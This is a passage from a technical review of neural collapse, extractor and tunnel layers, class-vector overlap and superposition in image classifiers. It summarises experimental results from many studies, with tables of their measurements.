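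CIFAR-100 was an exception for Parker and colleagues, who saw no significant decrease in its within-class spread during training. Newer measurements suggest that this was not a general property of tasks with many classes. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units, modelled on Parker and colleagues' design, for 300 epochs with ten random seeds. Their values for the last hidden layer, before and after training, were:

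| Dataset | Spread within classes relative to between | Distance of class means from a simplex |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.70 → 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.84 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.01 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 1.27 → 0.19 |

CIFAR-100 ended with the smallest spread of the four. After training began, the spread fell with depth, and it fell in every layer as training continued. This matches the main trend in the earlier work but not the early levelling-off. The angles changed much less than the spread. On MNIST, the spread measure fell by a factor of about 300 and the distance from a simplex by a factor of 2.6. A layer's spread can therefore be near zero even if its class means have not reached their final arrangement.

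### The extractor and the tunnel

Masarczyk and colleagues divide a trained network into two parts. The extractor builds features that let a linear readout tell the classes apart. The tunnel, made up of the remaining layers, compresses those features and adds little accuracy. They place the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter threshold. CINIC-10 in the table is a larger dataset with ten classes.

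| Network | Dataset | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The VGG-19 uses fewer than half of its layers to make the classes readable, while the ResNet-34 uses up to 88%. In fully connected networks, adding layers lengthens only the tunnel.

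In the tunnels of the fully connected network and the VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the numerical rank fell to about the number of classes. An orthogonal frame or a simplex would have about this rank, whereas low-rank bias in a very deep plain stack would favour only two or three directions. The rank does not prove that the class directions are orthogonal, since ten vectors can span ten dimensions at uneven angles.

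The tunnel also discards information. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained linear probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and their accuracy fell along with the rank in later layers. The extractor must therefore hold features that distinguish classes the network wasn't trained on, and the tunnel makes many of them harder for a linear probe to detect.

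The tunnel adds little accuracy, but the network depends on it. The tunnel's weights change much less during training than the extractor's, yet resetting them to their initial values considerably reduced the network's performance.

Results from networks that predict numbers instead of labels suggest that late layers adapt to the dimension of the target, not to the available width. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained eight-layer networks with 256 or 512 units per layer to reproduce the actions of simulated robots, which consist of two or three numbers. In the collapsed layers near the output, almost all the variation lay in as many directions as there were numbers to predict. When those numbers depended on fewer underlying quantities, the variation lay in correspondingly fewer directions. The networks collapsed this way only with weight decay. For a classifier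 with K equally common classes, the labels vary in K − 1 directions around their average, the same number that a simplex spans.

### Why K is the wrong number in the middle layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations in image classifiers first rises and then falls from input to output. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activations lie, even if that surface is curved. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a numerical rank of 2, because the circle spans two directions.

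Numerical rank also rose late in Masarczyk and colleagues' ResNet-34. It peaked at the 29th layer, at the end of the second-to-last group of residual blocks, and stayed higher than in the plain networks. On CIFAR-10, the linear probe reached 98% of the final accuracy at the same layer, so the network was using many more directions than it had classes when the classes were almost fully readable.

A middle layer with more units than classes may therefore still have too few dimensions for all its features to be orthogonal. If it represents 2,000 edges, textures and object parts in 512 dimensions, some of these features must overlap, however many classes the network has.

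The width of a convolutional layer depends on how researchers count it. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid produces 65,536 activations per image. Parker and colleagues treated all the activations of a layer as one long vector. Whittaker, Janik and Oz (2023), in *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence*, instead took the number of channels as the dimension, which is 64, 128, 256 and 512 in the four stages of a ResNet-18. They trained the network to separate pairs of image types, such as turbulent and chaotic fluid flows, and estimated the effective number of independent features it used at each stage. They needed this measure to compare the complexity of the tasks, because K was always 2 and the network reached 99% or 100% accuracy within one epoch on almost every task.

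### Directions that weaken without disappearing

A layer with a numerical rank of ten can still contain features besides the ten class directions. When the threshold is a thousandth of the largest variance, the rank leaves out any direction whose standard deviation is less than about 3% of the largest. Weak or rare features can easily fall below that.

The threshold for counting a direction as used matters a lot in networks trained on MNIST with three hidden layers of 128 units. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for changes to the weights of such networks that leave their outputs on 10,000 training images the same. One such change is to alter how a layer responds to directions that its inputs never use. Once the networks had an error of 0.1% or less, these changes made up at most 7% of the possible changes to the second and third hidden layers. Each of those layers receives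 129 inputs, including a constant, so the activations feeding them used at least 120 of 129 directions, counting any direction at least a billionth as strong as the strongest. These figures describe the first two hidden layers, not the penultimate one, but they show that a layer twelve times as wide as the number of classes can still use nearly every direction, if only faintly.

Most of the other harmless changes to the second hidden layer were possible because its ReLU units output zero for many images. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found a related pattern in their 4,096-unit layers. By the end of training, 24% to 29% of the last hidden layer's units output zero for the average class on three of the datasets, and 56% did on CIFAR-100. Most of these units were active for some other classes.

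Silent units can help to separate classes, since two uncentred class means in a ReLU layer are exactly orthogonal only if no unit responds to both classes. The networks didn't meet this condition. On MNIST, the average class had 1,058 silent units, so two such classes must share at least 1,980 active ones, and their uncentred means have a positive cosine. That cosine may be small, because a unit counts as active even if it responds to only one image. Centring also removes the part of the means that all the classes share.

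Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also mapped how strongly each pair of units is correlated within a class. As the spread within classes shrank, these patterns became less consistent between two random halves of the same class, and the differences between classes stayed uneven. This is compatible with neural collapse because a correlation ignores the size of the variation, so once the spread has almost vanished, it describes only the small variation that is left. Silent units explain part of the effect, but some of it remained after correcting for them.

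Evidence from weights is harder to interpret. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), Göring, London and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 2,000 units per layer on artificial functions that depend on a few inputs. They then applied the toy model's capacity formula to each layer's weights. With 20,000 training examples, a few weight directions in the first layer had substantial capacity and most had almost none, a pattern that "dissolves in deeper layers". This fits the idea that later layers combine features instead of giving each one a dimension. However, the main text links the sparse pattern to networks trained on true labels, while a figure caption links it to networks trained on shuffled labels. The result is also weak evidence about image classifiers, since Göring and colleagues caution that it depends strongly on training settings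 and that the relevant features are usually unknown.

### When the pattern appears in training

The late layers become low-dimensional very early in training. In the VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the numerical rank of the deeper layers dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there until the end. The division between extractor and tunnel was also visible in the weights from early in training. The number of strong directions in the late layers therefore becomes roughly fixed long before their angles do.

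It takes longer for the layers to reduce D evenly. In He and Su's 20-layer network, D sometimes increased with depth before training. The layers near the input then improved first, and the later ones caught up. By epoch 100, D fell by a nearly constant factor from each layer to the next, with a correlation of −0.996 between log D and depth. But D in the last hidden layer kept changing until after epoch 400, so neural collapse came well after this regular pattern.

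Lanzillotta and Hofmann's study of weight changes also suggests that directions settle early. Of the harmless directions they found when the training error first reached 0.1%, on average more than 99% were still harmless at epoch 500, and training had added new ones. The number of silent units changed much later. In Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks on CIFAR-10, the average class had 569 silent units at the start, 124 partway through training and 998 at the end. If training stops soon after a network fits its data, the network may therefore have a few strong directions in its late layers but lack the sharp differences between classes that appear in the final phase of training.

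### Harder tasks collapse in later layers

On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Parker and colleagues found shallower layers in which the nearest class mean already gave the same label as the whole network for every training image. On CIFAR-100, this happened only in the final layers. He and Su found a similar order when they varied the number of layers. The classes separated best at a depth of 6 for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

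Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of classes. They trained networks on 30%, 50% or all of the classes in a dataset, with the same number of training steps. In the ResNet-34, the tunnel started at layers 19, 19 and 21 on CIFAR-10, and at layers 30, 30 and 31 on CIFAR-100. The start moved by only one layer between 30 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but by nine between all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 30 classes of CIFAR-100, so the kind of classes seems to matter at least as much as their number. Differences of a single layer mean little, since the tunnel in the VGG-19 trained on all of CIFAR-100 started at layer 8 in one experiment and at layer 9 in another.

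Width has a smaller effect. When Masarczyk and colleagues widened a VGG-19 from a quarter of the usual number of channels to the full number, the tunnel started at layer 7 instead of 8, and doubling the full number made no further difference. The start of the tunnel moved from layer 15 to 13 in a ResNet-18, and from 24 to 20 and then back to 24 in a ResNet-34. A wide network is therefore likely to have several layers in which class directions dominate if the task is easy, but may have only one or two, just before the output, if the task is hard and has many classes.

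## Do class directions overlap in classifiers that have width to spare?

With ten classes and ordinary weight decay, class vectors come close to a simplex. With 100 or more classes, the vectors of similar classes, such as two species of shark, stay closer together than those of unrelated classes, even in layers with twice as many units as classes. Lack of room probably doesn't explain this, because researchers have removed some of the overlap without reducing accuracy. Very strong weight decay also appears to make class directions uneven in a wide layer, though the evidence comes from one dataset.

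### Measuring overlap and its effect on attacks

Stevinson and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained vision transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They used a ResNet-50 for STL-10, which has ten classes but only 5,000 labelled images. They inserted a linear layer before the class scores and varied its width d from K/5 to K, where K is the number of classes. At each width, they trained five networks with different random seeds.

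The measure of overlap is the mean absolute cosine over all pairs of class vectors. It is 0 for an orthogonal frame and 1/(K − 1) for a simplex, where K is the number of classes.

They also tested whether this overlap shapes adversarial attacks on image classifiers, as it did in their small linear networks. For an attack that changes the predicted label from class s to class t, the first quantity is again the overlap of every other class i with the difference between the two class vectors:

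rᵢ = wᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ).

The second quantity, aᵢ, estimates how much the attack's change to the pixels raises or lowers the logit of class i. It is the dot product of that change with the gradient of the logit. For each successful attack, Stevinson and colleagues correlated the two lists, leaving out classes s and t because any successful attack has to lower one and raise the other.

One attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit, as expected from the class vectors. In a perfect simplex or orthogonal frame, every rᵢ is zero because each remaining class overlaps equally with s and t. A high correlation therefore requires uneven overlaps, but they can be small because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

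### What happens as the layer gets wider

The results for the vision transformers, with attacks that changed each colour value by at most 2/255 of its range, were:

| Dataset | Width d | Test accuracy | Average overlap | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
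| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 66.3% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.2% | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 40 | 55.5% | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 58.8% | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Wider layers had less overlap, and attacks on them disturbed the other classes less predictably. Since the researchers set the width themselves, this is good evidence that a shortage of dimensions causes overlap. Overlap is hard to avoid in two dimensions, where ten vectors have an average overlap of 0.61 even when spaced evenly around a circle.

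Lower accuracy in the narrow networks doesn't explain why their class directions overlap more. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 94.5% to 97.2% between widths 2 and 10, while overlap fell from 0.60 to 0.12. An MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, showed nearly the same fall in overlap.

The overlap affected the form of the attacks much more than their success. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 11.5% at width 2 and 13.8% at width 10. Relative to accuracy on unaltered images, the attacks removed about 80% of the correct predictions in the narrow network and 85% in the wide one. Stevinson and colleagues take the uniformly low accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from reduced capacity. The low accuracy also suggests that overlap between class vectors is not the main reason these image classifiers are vulnerable.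 In their small artificial networks, by contrast, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded once there were as many hidden units as classes.

### How large is the overlap that remains?

The average overlap we should expect depends on the number of classes, so comparing 0.06 with 0.12 directly can mislead. It is more useful to compare each overlap with that of a simplex and that of random vectors, whose average absolute cosine in d dimensions is about √(2/(πd)). The two right-hand columns below follow from these formulas and were not published by Stevinson and colleagues.

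| Dataset, with d = K | Measured overlap | Simplex | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

With ten classes, the measured overlap is almost exactly that of a simplex. It is about six times the simplex value with 100 classes and about twelve times with 200. On average, the TinyImageNet vectors overlap about as much as random ones, although the layer has enough units for them all to be orthogonal.

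Networks trained with different seeds arrange their class vectors similarly. Stevinson and colleagues compared the cosines for the same pairs of classes across such networks. At full width, the correlation between networks was 0.92 for CIFAR-100 and 0.99 for TinyImageNet. Random vectors would give a correlation near zero, as would a simplex disturbed only by random errors. Even on CIFAR-10, where the overlap is close to the simplex value, the correlation was 0.80. The small departures from a simplex therefore follow a pattern set by the data. Stevinson and colleagues observed that the vectors of similar classes, such as cat and dog, tend to be closer together.

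An average of 0.06 is also compatible with strong overlap between a few similar classes and very little between the rest. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes. If every pair within a group had a cosine of 0.5, those pairs would add only 0.02 to the average over all pairs.

Some of this overlap might disappear with different training. Stevinson and colleagues stopped training when progress stalled, but neural collapse strengthens long after a network has fitted its data. They also used Mixup and CutMix, which combine two training images and their labels. An image can then contain two classes, whereas in the theory that predicts a simplex, each image has only one.

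### Ten classes in 384 dimensions

The layers in the bottleneck experiments had at most K units. To study a much wider layer, Stevinson and colleagues removed the inserted layer, which left 384 units for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and varied the weight decay. They measured the effective dimension of the activations, which is the number of principal components (the independent directions of greatest variation) needed to account for 95% of the variance.

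| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that regularisation creates an effective bottleneck, so superposition can make a network vulnerable even when its layer is much wider than the number of classes. The trend agrees with the theory that weight decay favours solutions with fewer directions. But there are several reasons to doubt that superposition explains the whole table.

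The effective dimension can be low even when classes don't share directions. If the activations of ten equally common classes collapse to a perfect simplex, they vary equally in nine directions, and it takes all nine to account for 95% of the variance. The fall from 29 to 9 could therefore come entirely from a loss of variation within classes.

The last two rows are stronger evidence. In a simplex, eight directions account for at most 89% of the variance and six for at most 67%, so networks in which eight or six directions account for 95% can't have an even simplex in this layer. Either some class means overlap or some are much shorter than others. The cosines between class vectors would help distinguish these possibilities, but Stevinson and colleagues report only the correlation with attacks for these networks.

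Whether this counts as superposition again depends on whether the number of classes is compared with the layer's width or with the number of directions in use, its effective dimension. Stevinson and colleagues' formal definition uses the width, but for this experiment they use the effective dimension, which makes even a perfect simplex superposition. The correlation also rose from 0.14 to 0.40 while the effective dimension was still at least ten, so it increased without the classes outnumbering the effective dimensions.

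Finally, the highest weight decay setting is 20 times the 0.1 used in the bottleneck experiments. At 0.1, the correlation in the 384-unit layer was about the same as in a ten-unit layer, where the overlap was close to that of a simplex. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect substantial class overlap in a ten-class network with ordinary weight decay. It suggests that strong weight decay can make the class directions uneven, but it covers only one architecture on one dataset, so it can't establish how common this is.

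### ImageNet classifiers with more than 1,000 units

Classifiers trained on ImageNet are a harder test because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, computed the cosine between every pair of class vectors in 42 trained models. The models included ResNets with 2,048 units in the penultimate layer and VGG networks with 4,096.

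In every model, the class vectors formed groups that resembled those in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. In a ResNet-101, the five classes nearest to the tiger shark were the white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver, sturgeon and stingray. The five nearest to the ski were the snowmobile, alp, ski mask, bobsled and snowplow. Some of these neighbours are similar objects, while others tend to appear in similar scenes.

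Filus and Domańska ranked all pairs of classes by cosine and by closeness in WordNet, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. Five of the models show how loosely the result is related to width:

| Model | Width d | Rank correlation with WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4,096 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 2,048 | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 768 | 0.32 |

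The widest network has the highest correlation of all 42 models, and two ResNets of the same width have noticeably different correlations. If these groups arose mainly from a shortage of dimensions, they should be weaker in the wide networks. However, rank correlation depends only on the order of the cosines, so very small departures from a simplex could produce the same ranking as large ones.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) links these cosines to the mistakes that networks make. It combines the class-vector cosines of ten ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, into one measure of distance between classes. The same broad groups of classes appeared in the different architectures, though the exact order of neighbours varied. Bersch, Tran and Roig then cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes.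 In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the distance between the object's class and the background's class increased, with a total drop of between 9 and 19 percentage points.

Bersch and colleagues also showed the models backgrounds with no object. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the removed object's class, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance. Distances based on WordNet or on text descriptions of the classes didn't reproduce the steady fall in accuracy. The class vectors therefore seem to reflect what photographs of each class look like, including their backgrounds, more than what the labels mean. Like the ranking by Filus and Domańska, this measure discards the absolute size of the cosines, because they were rescaled before the models were combined.

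### Similar classes move together, then apart

Measurements during training show when this structure appears. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) trained six kinds of network on Mini-ImageNet, which contains 100 ImageNet classes. All six have several times as many penultimate units as classes. They tracked each class's average cosine with all other classes and with the 5% most similar to it.

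The average cosine over all pairs of classes stayed close to zero, which Filus and Żarski interpret as a tendency towards orthogonality. This is weak evidence, because any K vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of −1/(K − 1), however tightly some of them cluster. The cosines between the most similar classes are more informative. They rose early in training, peaked after about 15 epochs in convolutional networks and 40 in transformers, and then fell before levelling off. Groups of related classes were still clearly visible after 200 epochs. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

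The way cross-entropy changes class vectors suggests a reason for this rise and fall. For an image with activations h, one step of gradient descent changes the vector of class i by

η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h,

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. Suppose that ten of 100 equally common classes have fur and that an untrained network gives every class a probability of 0.01. One image from each class then adds 0.99 units of the fur direction to the cat vector and subtracts 0.01 for each of the nine other furry classes. The net gain is 0.90, and the other furry classes gain the same amount, so their vectors move closer together. Later, the network rarely mistakes a dog for a truck but still gives dogs a substantial probability of being cats. Dog images then subtract much more from the cat vector than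 truck images do, which pushes the cat and dog vectors apart.

Activations follow a similar course. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) measured distances between ImageNet classes in the activations of a ResNet-50. Their correlation with WordNet distances rose rapidly in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the top layers halfway through training, and then declined. The network also learned broad categories first. It took six epochs to reach 95% of its final accuracy at distinguishing animals, artefacts and everything else, compared with 64 epochs for random groups of the same sizes.

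Malashin and colleagues describe neural collapse as the end of this process, when each class forms its own cluster and the relations between classes have disappeared. On this view, overlap between similar classes in a wide layer is partly due to unfinished training. But Filus and Żarski trained their networks for 400 epochs, and the similarities between classes levelled off long before the end, so ordinary training may never remove them completely.

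### Predicting one class from a few others

If every class had its own orthogonal direction, the logits of other classes should say little about whether an image shows an egret. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories*, found that they can say a great deal. For a chosen class i, they looked for weights θⱼ that make

zᵢ ≈ Σ θⱼ zⱼ, summed over the other classes,

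for almost every image. They minimised the average squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero.

In a ResNet-50, Feng and colleagues approximated the logit for the great white egret as 0.57 times the ostrich logit, plus 0.36 times the blue heron's, 0.31 times the spoonbill's and 0.03 times the white stork's, with a relative error of 6.8%. When this sum replaced the original logit, the network still recognised 92% of egret images, the same share as before. In a ResNet-18, which has fewer units than classes, a similar replacement for the jellyfish logit reduced the share of jellyfish images recognised from 84% to 72%. They also report that overall accuracy hardly changed, but this is a lenient test because only one class in 1,000 has a new logit.

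The egret result is hard to reconcile with orthogonal class vectors. Apart from the constants, the prediction error is the dot product of the activations with wᵢ − Σ θⱼwⱼ. If the class vectors were orthogonal unit vectors, this difference vector would have length 1.25. To keep the error small, almost all of that vector would have to lie in directions that the activations barely use. Weight decay shrinks weights in such directions because they do nothing to reduce the training loss. The egret vector therefore more likely overlaps with those of the other birds.

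Some of the combinations look odd. In a small vision transformer, the logit for the komondor depended on two other dog classes and on the swab, a kind of mop. A komondor's long white cords look like a mop, though Feng and colleagues consider the combination peculiar. Other examples are harder to explain, such as the jellyfish depending on the "spot" class.

These are selected cases, so they don't show how many of the 1,000 classes can be replaced by a few others. In a second experiment covering more classes, Feng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 900 ImageNet classes, froze it, and fitted weighted sums of its 900 logits to recognise the other 100. Accuracy on all 1,000 classes was 68.0%, compared with 68.5% for a network trained on all of them from the start. Each new class's vector is a weighted sum of the old class vectors, so it can't be orthogonal to all of them. A ResNet-50 can evidently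 recognise many classes well without giving each one a direction outside the span of the others.

### Shortage of room or similarity?

The bottleneck experiments show that a shortage of dimensions increases overlap, but that can't be the only cause, because a layer with 2,048 units has room for 1,000 orthogonal class vectors. Networks also don't seem to need the overlap they learn. Feng and colleagues trained networks for 60 epochs, then for another 30 with a penalty on the average product of the logits of two classes that depended on each other. In the ResNet-50, the weight linking the two classes fell from 1.10 to less than 0.001, and accuracy rose slightly, from 76.4% to 76.7%. They removed only one dependency per network, so the result doesn't show that all classes could become orthogonal without losing accuracy. But the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained with a fixed simplex as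 the last layer also suggest that the learned overlap is unnecessary, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Overlap can also be useful when features are related. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. If two words often appear together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, interference between them can help because each word helps reconstruct the other. With 200 hidden units, related words formed distinct clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 units and returned when the researchers added weight decay.

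Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by comparing the weights that two solutions need. Storing each word separately and filtering out interference takes a total squared weight about equal to the number of words. Storing only the main directions in which words vary together takes a total about equal to the number of hidden units, which is much smaller. The experiment shows that width alone doesn't determine how much related features cluster. It doesn't show what happens in a layer with room for every word, because even 800 units are far too few for 10,000 words.

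When each image has only one label, the cat and dog classes can't reinforce each other in quite the same way, although they share visual evidence. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of class vectors in image classifiers probably reflects which classes the network confuses, with hard-to-distinguish classes close together.

They tested this with a vision transformer pretrained on more than 14 million ImageNet images, then trained further on CIFAR-10 with the same narrow layers as before. It classified nearly every image correctly. Its class vectors were almost equally spaced, and the order of the classes varied randomly between seeds, whereas the networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had arranged their classes consistently. A narrow layer forces some overlap in both cases, but similarity seems to influence which classes overlap only while they are still hard for the network to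 tell apart. This may also help explain why relations between classes persist in ImageNet classifiers such as Feng and colleagues' ResNet-50, which mislabels almost a quarter of its test images despite having twice as many units as classes.

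## What do the final layers represent besides the classes?

The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has more than enough dimensions to keep all the ImageNet class directions orthogonal. But it could still need superposition if it also represents many other features. Complete neural collapse would leave no other features, because all training images of a class would have identical activations.

The final layers of trained networks represent more than the classes. Small differences between representations of examples in the same class can reveal categories missing from the labels, and some units in late layers respond to several unrelated things. These findings don't show that the layers represent more features than they have dimensions.

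### Recovering ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether collapse erases the differences between images that share a label. They paired the ten CIFAR-10 classes arbitrarily, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The network collapsed by the usual measures. The spread within each merged class fell towards zero, and the five class means approached a simplex.

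If this collapse were complete, images of airplanes and dogs would have the same activations. Yang and colleagues computed the average squared distance between the activations of images from each pair of original classes. At the end of training, airplane images were close to dog images but closer to other airplane images.

They then tried to reconstruct the original labels from the activations alone:

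1. They mapped the activations of each merged class onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together.
2. They divided the points of each merged class into two clusters with a standard clustering algorithm, k-means.
3. They used the ten clusters as labels to train a new linear readout on the network's activations.
4. They tested this readout on the CIFAR-10 test set, matching clusters to original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

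The readout was more than 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The only outside information was the number of clusters and the final matching, so the activations must have distinguished the original classes. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs, so they probably weren't just a result of stopping training too early.

The differences that remain depend on what the images look like. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to recognise the 20 groups of related classes in CIFAR-100. Within one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. When the researchers formed the 20 groups at random instead, the original classes were much easier to tell apart.

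In another experiment, they split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two and trained the network on the resulting 20 labels. The activations still formed ten clusters early in training, and traces of these remained at the end. Zhu and colleagues had shown that networks can collapse even when the labels are random. Together, the experiments suggest that the labels determine the large-scale arrangement of the activations, while the images determine much of the small variation around it.

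Yang and colleagues found this finer structure in ResNets and DenseNets trained on the merged labels, but not in VGG networks, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. The VGG result may be related to the long tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues found in a VGG-19, since tunnels discard information about classes outside the training task. Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn to keep four well-separated clusters of data apart when the clusters share two labels. The proof assumes particular relations between the amount of data, its dimension and the starting weights.

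### Variation outside the span of the class means

In the five-label experiment, the centred class means span four of the layer's 512 dimensions, and after collapse the class vectors lie in almost the same four. A difference between airplanes and dogs changes the logits if it lies within these four dimensions, but has almost no effect on them if it lies in the other 508, so the training loss does little to change it there directly.

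Yang and colleagues didn't measure how the surviving differences divide between these two parts of the space. The division can't be inferred from the accuracy of their readout, because a linear readout can distinguish ten classes even in two dimensions.

More direct evidence comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another. After a network is trained on new classes, its last layer often fails on the old ones, but a new linear readout trained on the same activations can still tell them apart. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls the failure of the last layer shallow forgetting and the loss of separability in the activations deep forgetting. It compares the two in ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a dataset of bird species.

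Mixing a small stored sample of old images into later training prevented most deep forgetting. Preventing shallow forgetting took far more stored images, and the gap between the two closed only when the researchers kept nearly all the old images. Networks pretrained on other data showed almost no deep forgetting.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-100 without stored images, the projection of the old class means onto the span of the current class means dropped to nearly zero soon after each change of task. It was then as small as for classes the network had not yet encountered. Anything that still distinguished the average activations of the old classes therefore lay almost entirely outside that span.

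Their theory explains why this information can last. Once the class vectors align with the class means, training changes the activations only within the span of those means. The part of an old class's mean outside that span stays fixed without weight decay. With weight decay, each training step multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, it would halve in about 14,000 steps.

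Weight decay also has an opposite effect, because it keeps the mean activations of the current classes from growing. In this theory, longer means increase the spread of the old classes' activations and make those classes harder to separate. The measured projections support the theory's assumption that a network treats forgotten classes like classes it has never seen.

The dimensions that the current classes leave free can hold other features, but these experiments don't show that the layer uses all its dimensions. Separating the means of the ten clusters that Yang and colleagues recovered takes at most nine of the 512 dimensions, so a network could represent all ten clusters without superposition.

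### Features in single units

Researchers have also looked for features besides the classes in single units. *Linking in Style* (2024) describes the effect of perturbing each of the 2,048 units in the layer before the class scores of a ResNet-50. Perturbing some units changed the probability of a single class by more than 0.15 on average, and a few units had this effect on several classes. Units that affected several classes could encode properties such as colour or the length of an animal's snout.

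*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) sorts the units of a ResNet-50 v2 by matching them to text labels. In the last layer, 146 units matched dog-related concepts, 34 matched insects, 32 food and 31 birds. The analysis also found a cluster for Chinese text, which appears in the training photographs of some classes but is not itself an ImageNet class. For the ox class, it found three units for horns.

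These results confirm that the network has units for parts, colours and accidental cues as well as for whole objects. But giving each unit one label can't reveal more features than there are units, so to find evidence of superposition, researchers have to look at units that respond to more than one thing, or at directions that combine several units.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest known example of a polysemantic neuron in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. The best-known examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* (2020). One of its later units responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images that strongly activate this unit, the images contained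 whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share.

They also followed a car feature from one layer to the next. In a middle-to-late layer, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and no neuron of the earlier kind remains.

Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They proposed that it saves neurons for more important features, and that it does little harm because a later layer can separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

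The car circuit is good evidence that polysemantic neurons don't arise only because a network can't separate two things, since InceptionV1 separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. The circuit is weaker evidence that the layer lacked room, because Olah and colleagues didn't count the layer's features or measure the angles between the car and dog directions. A car direction spread over several dog neurons could still be orthogonal to every dog direction, as in the rotation example. Both examples also come from layers before the penultimate one.

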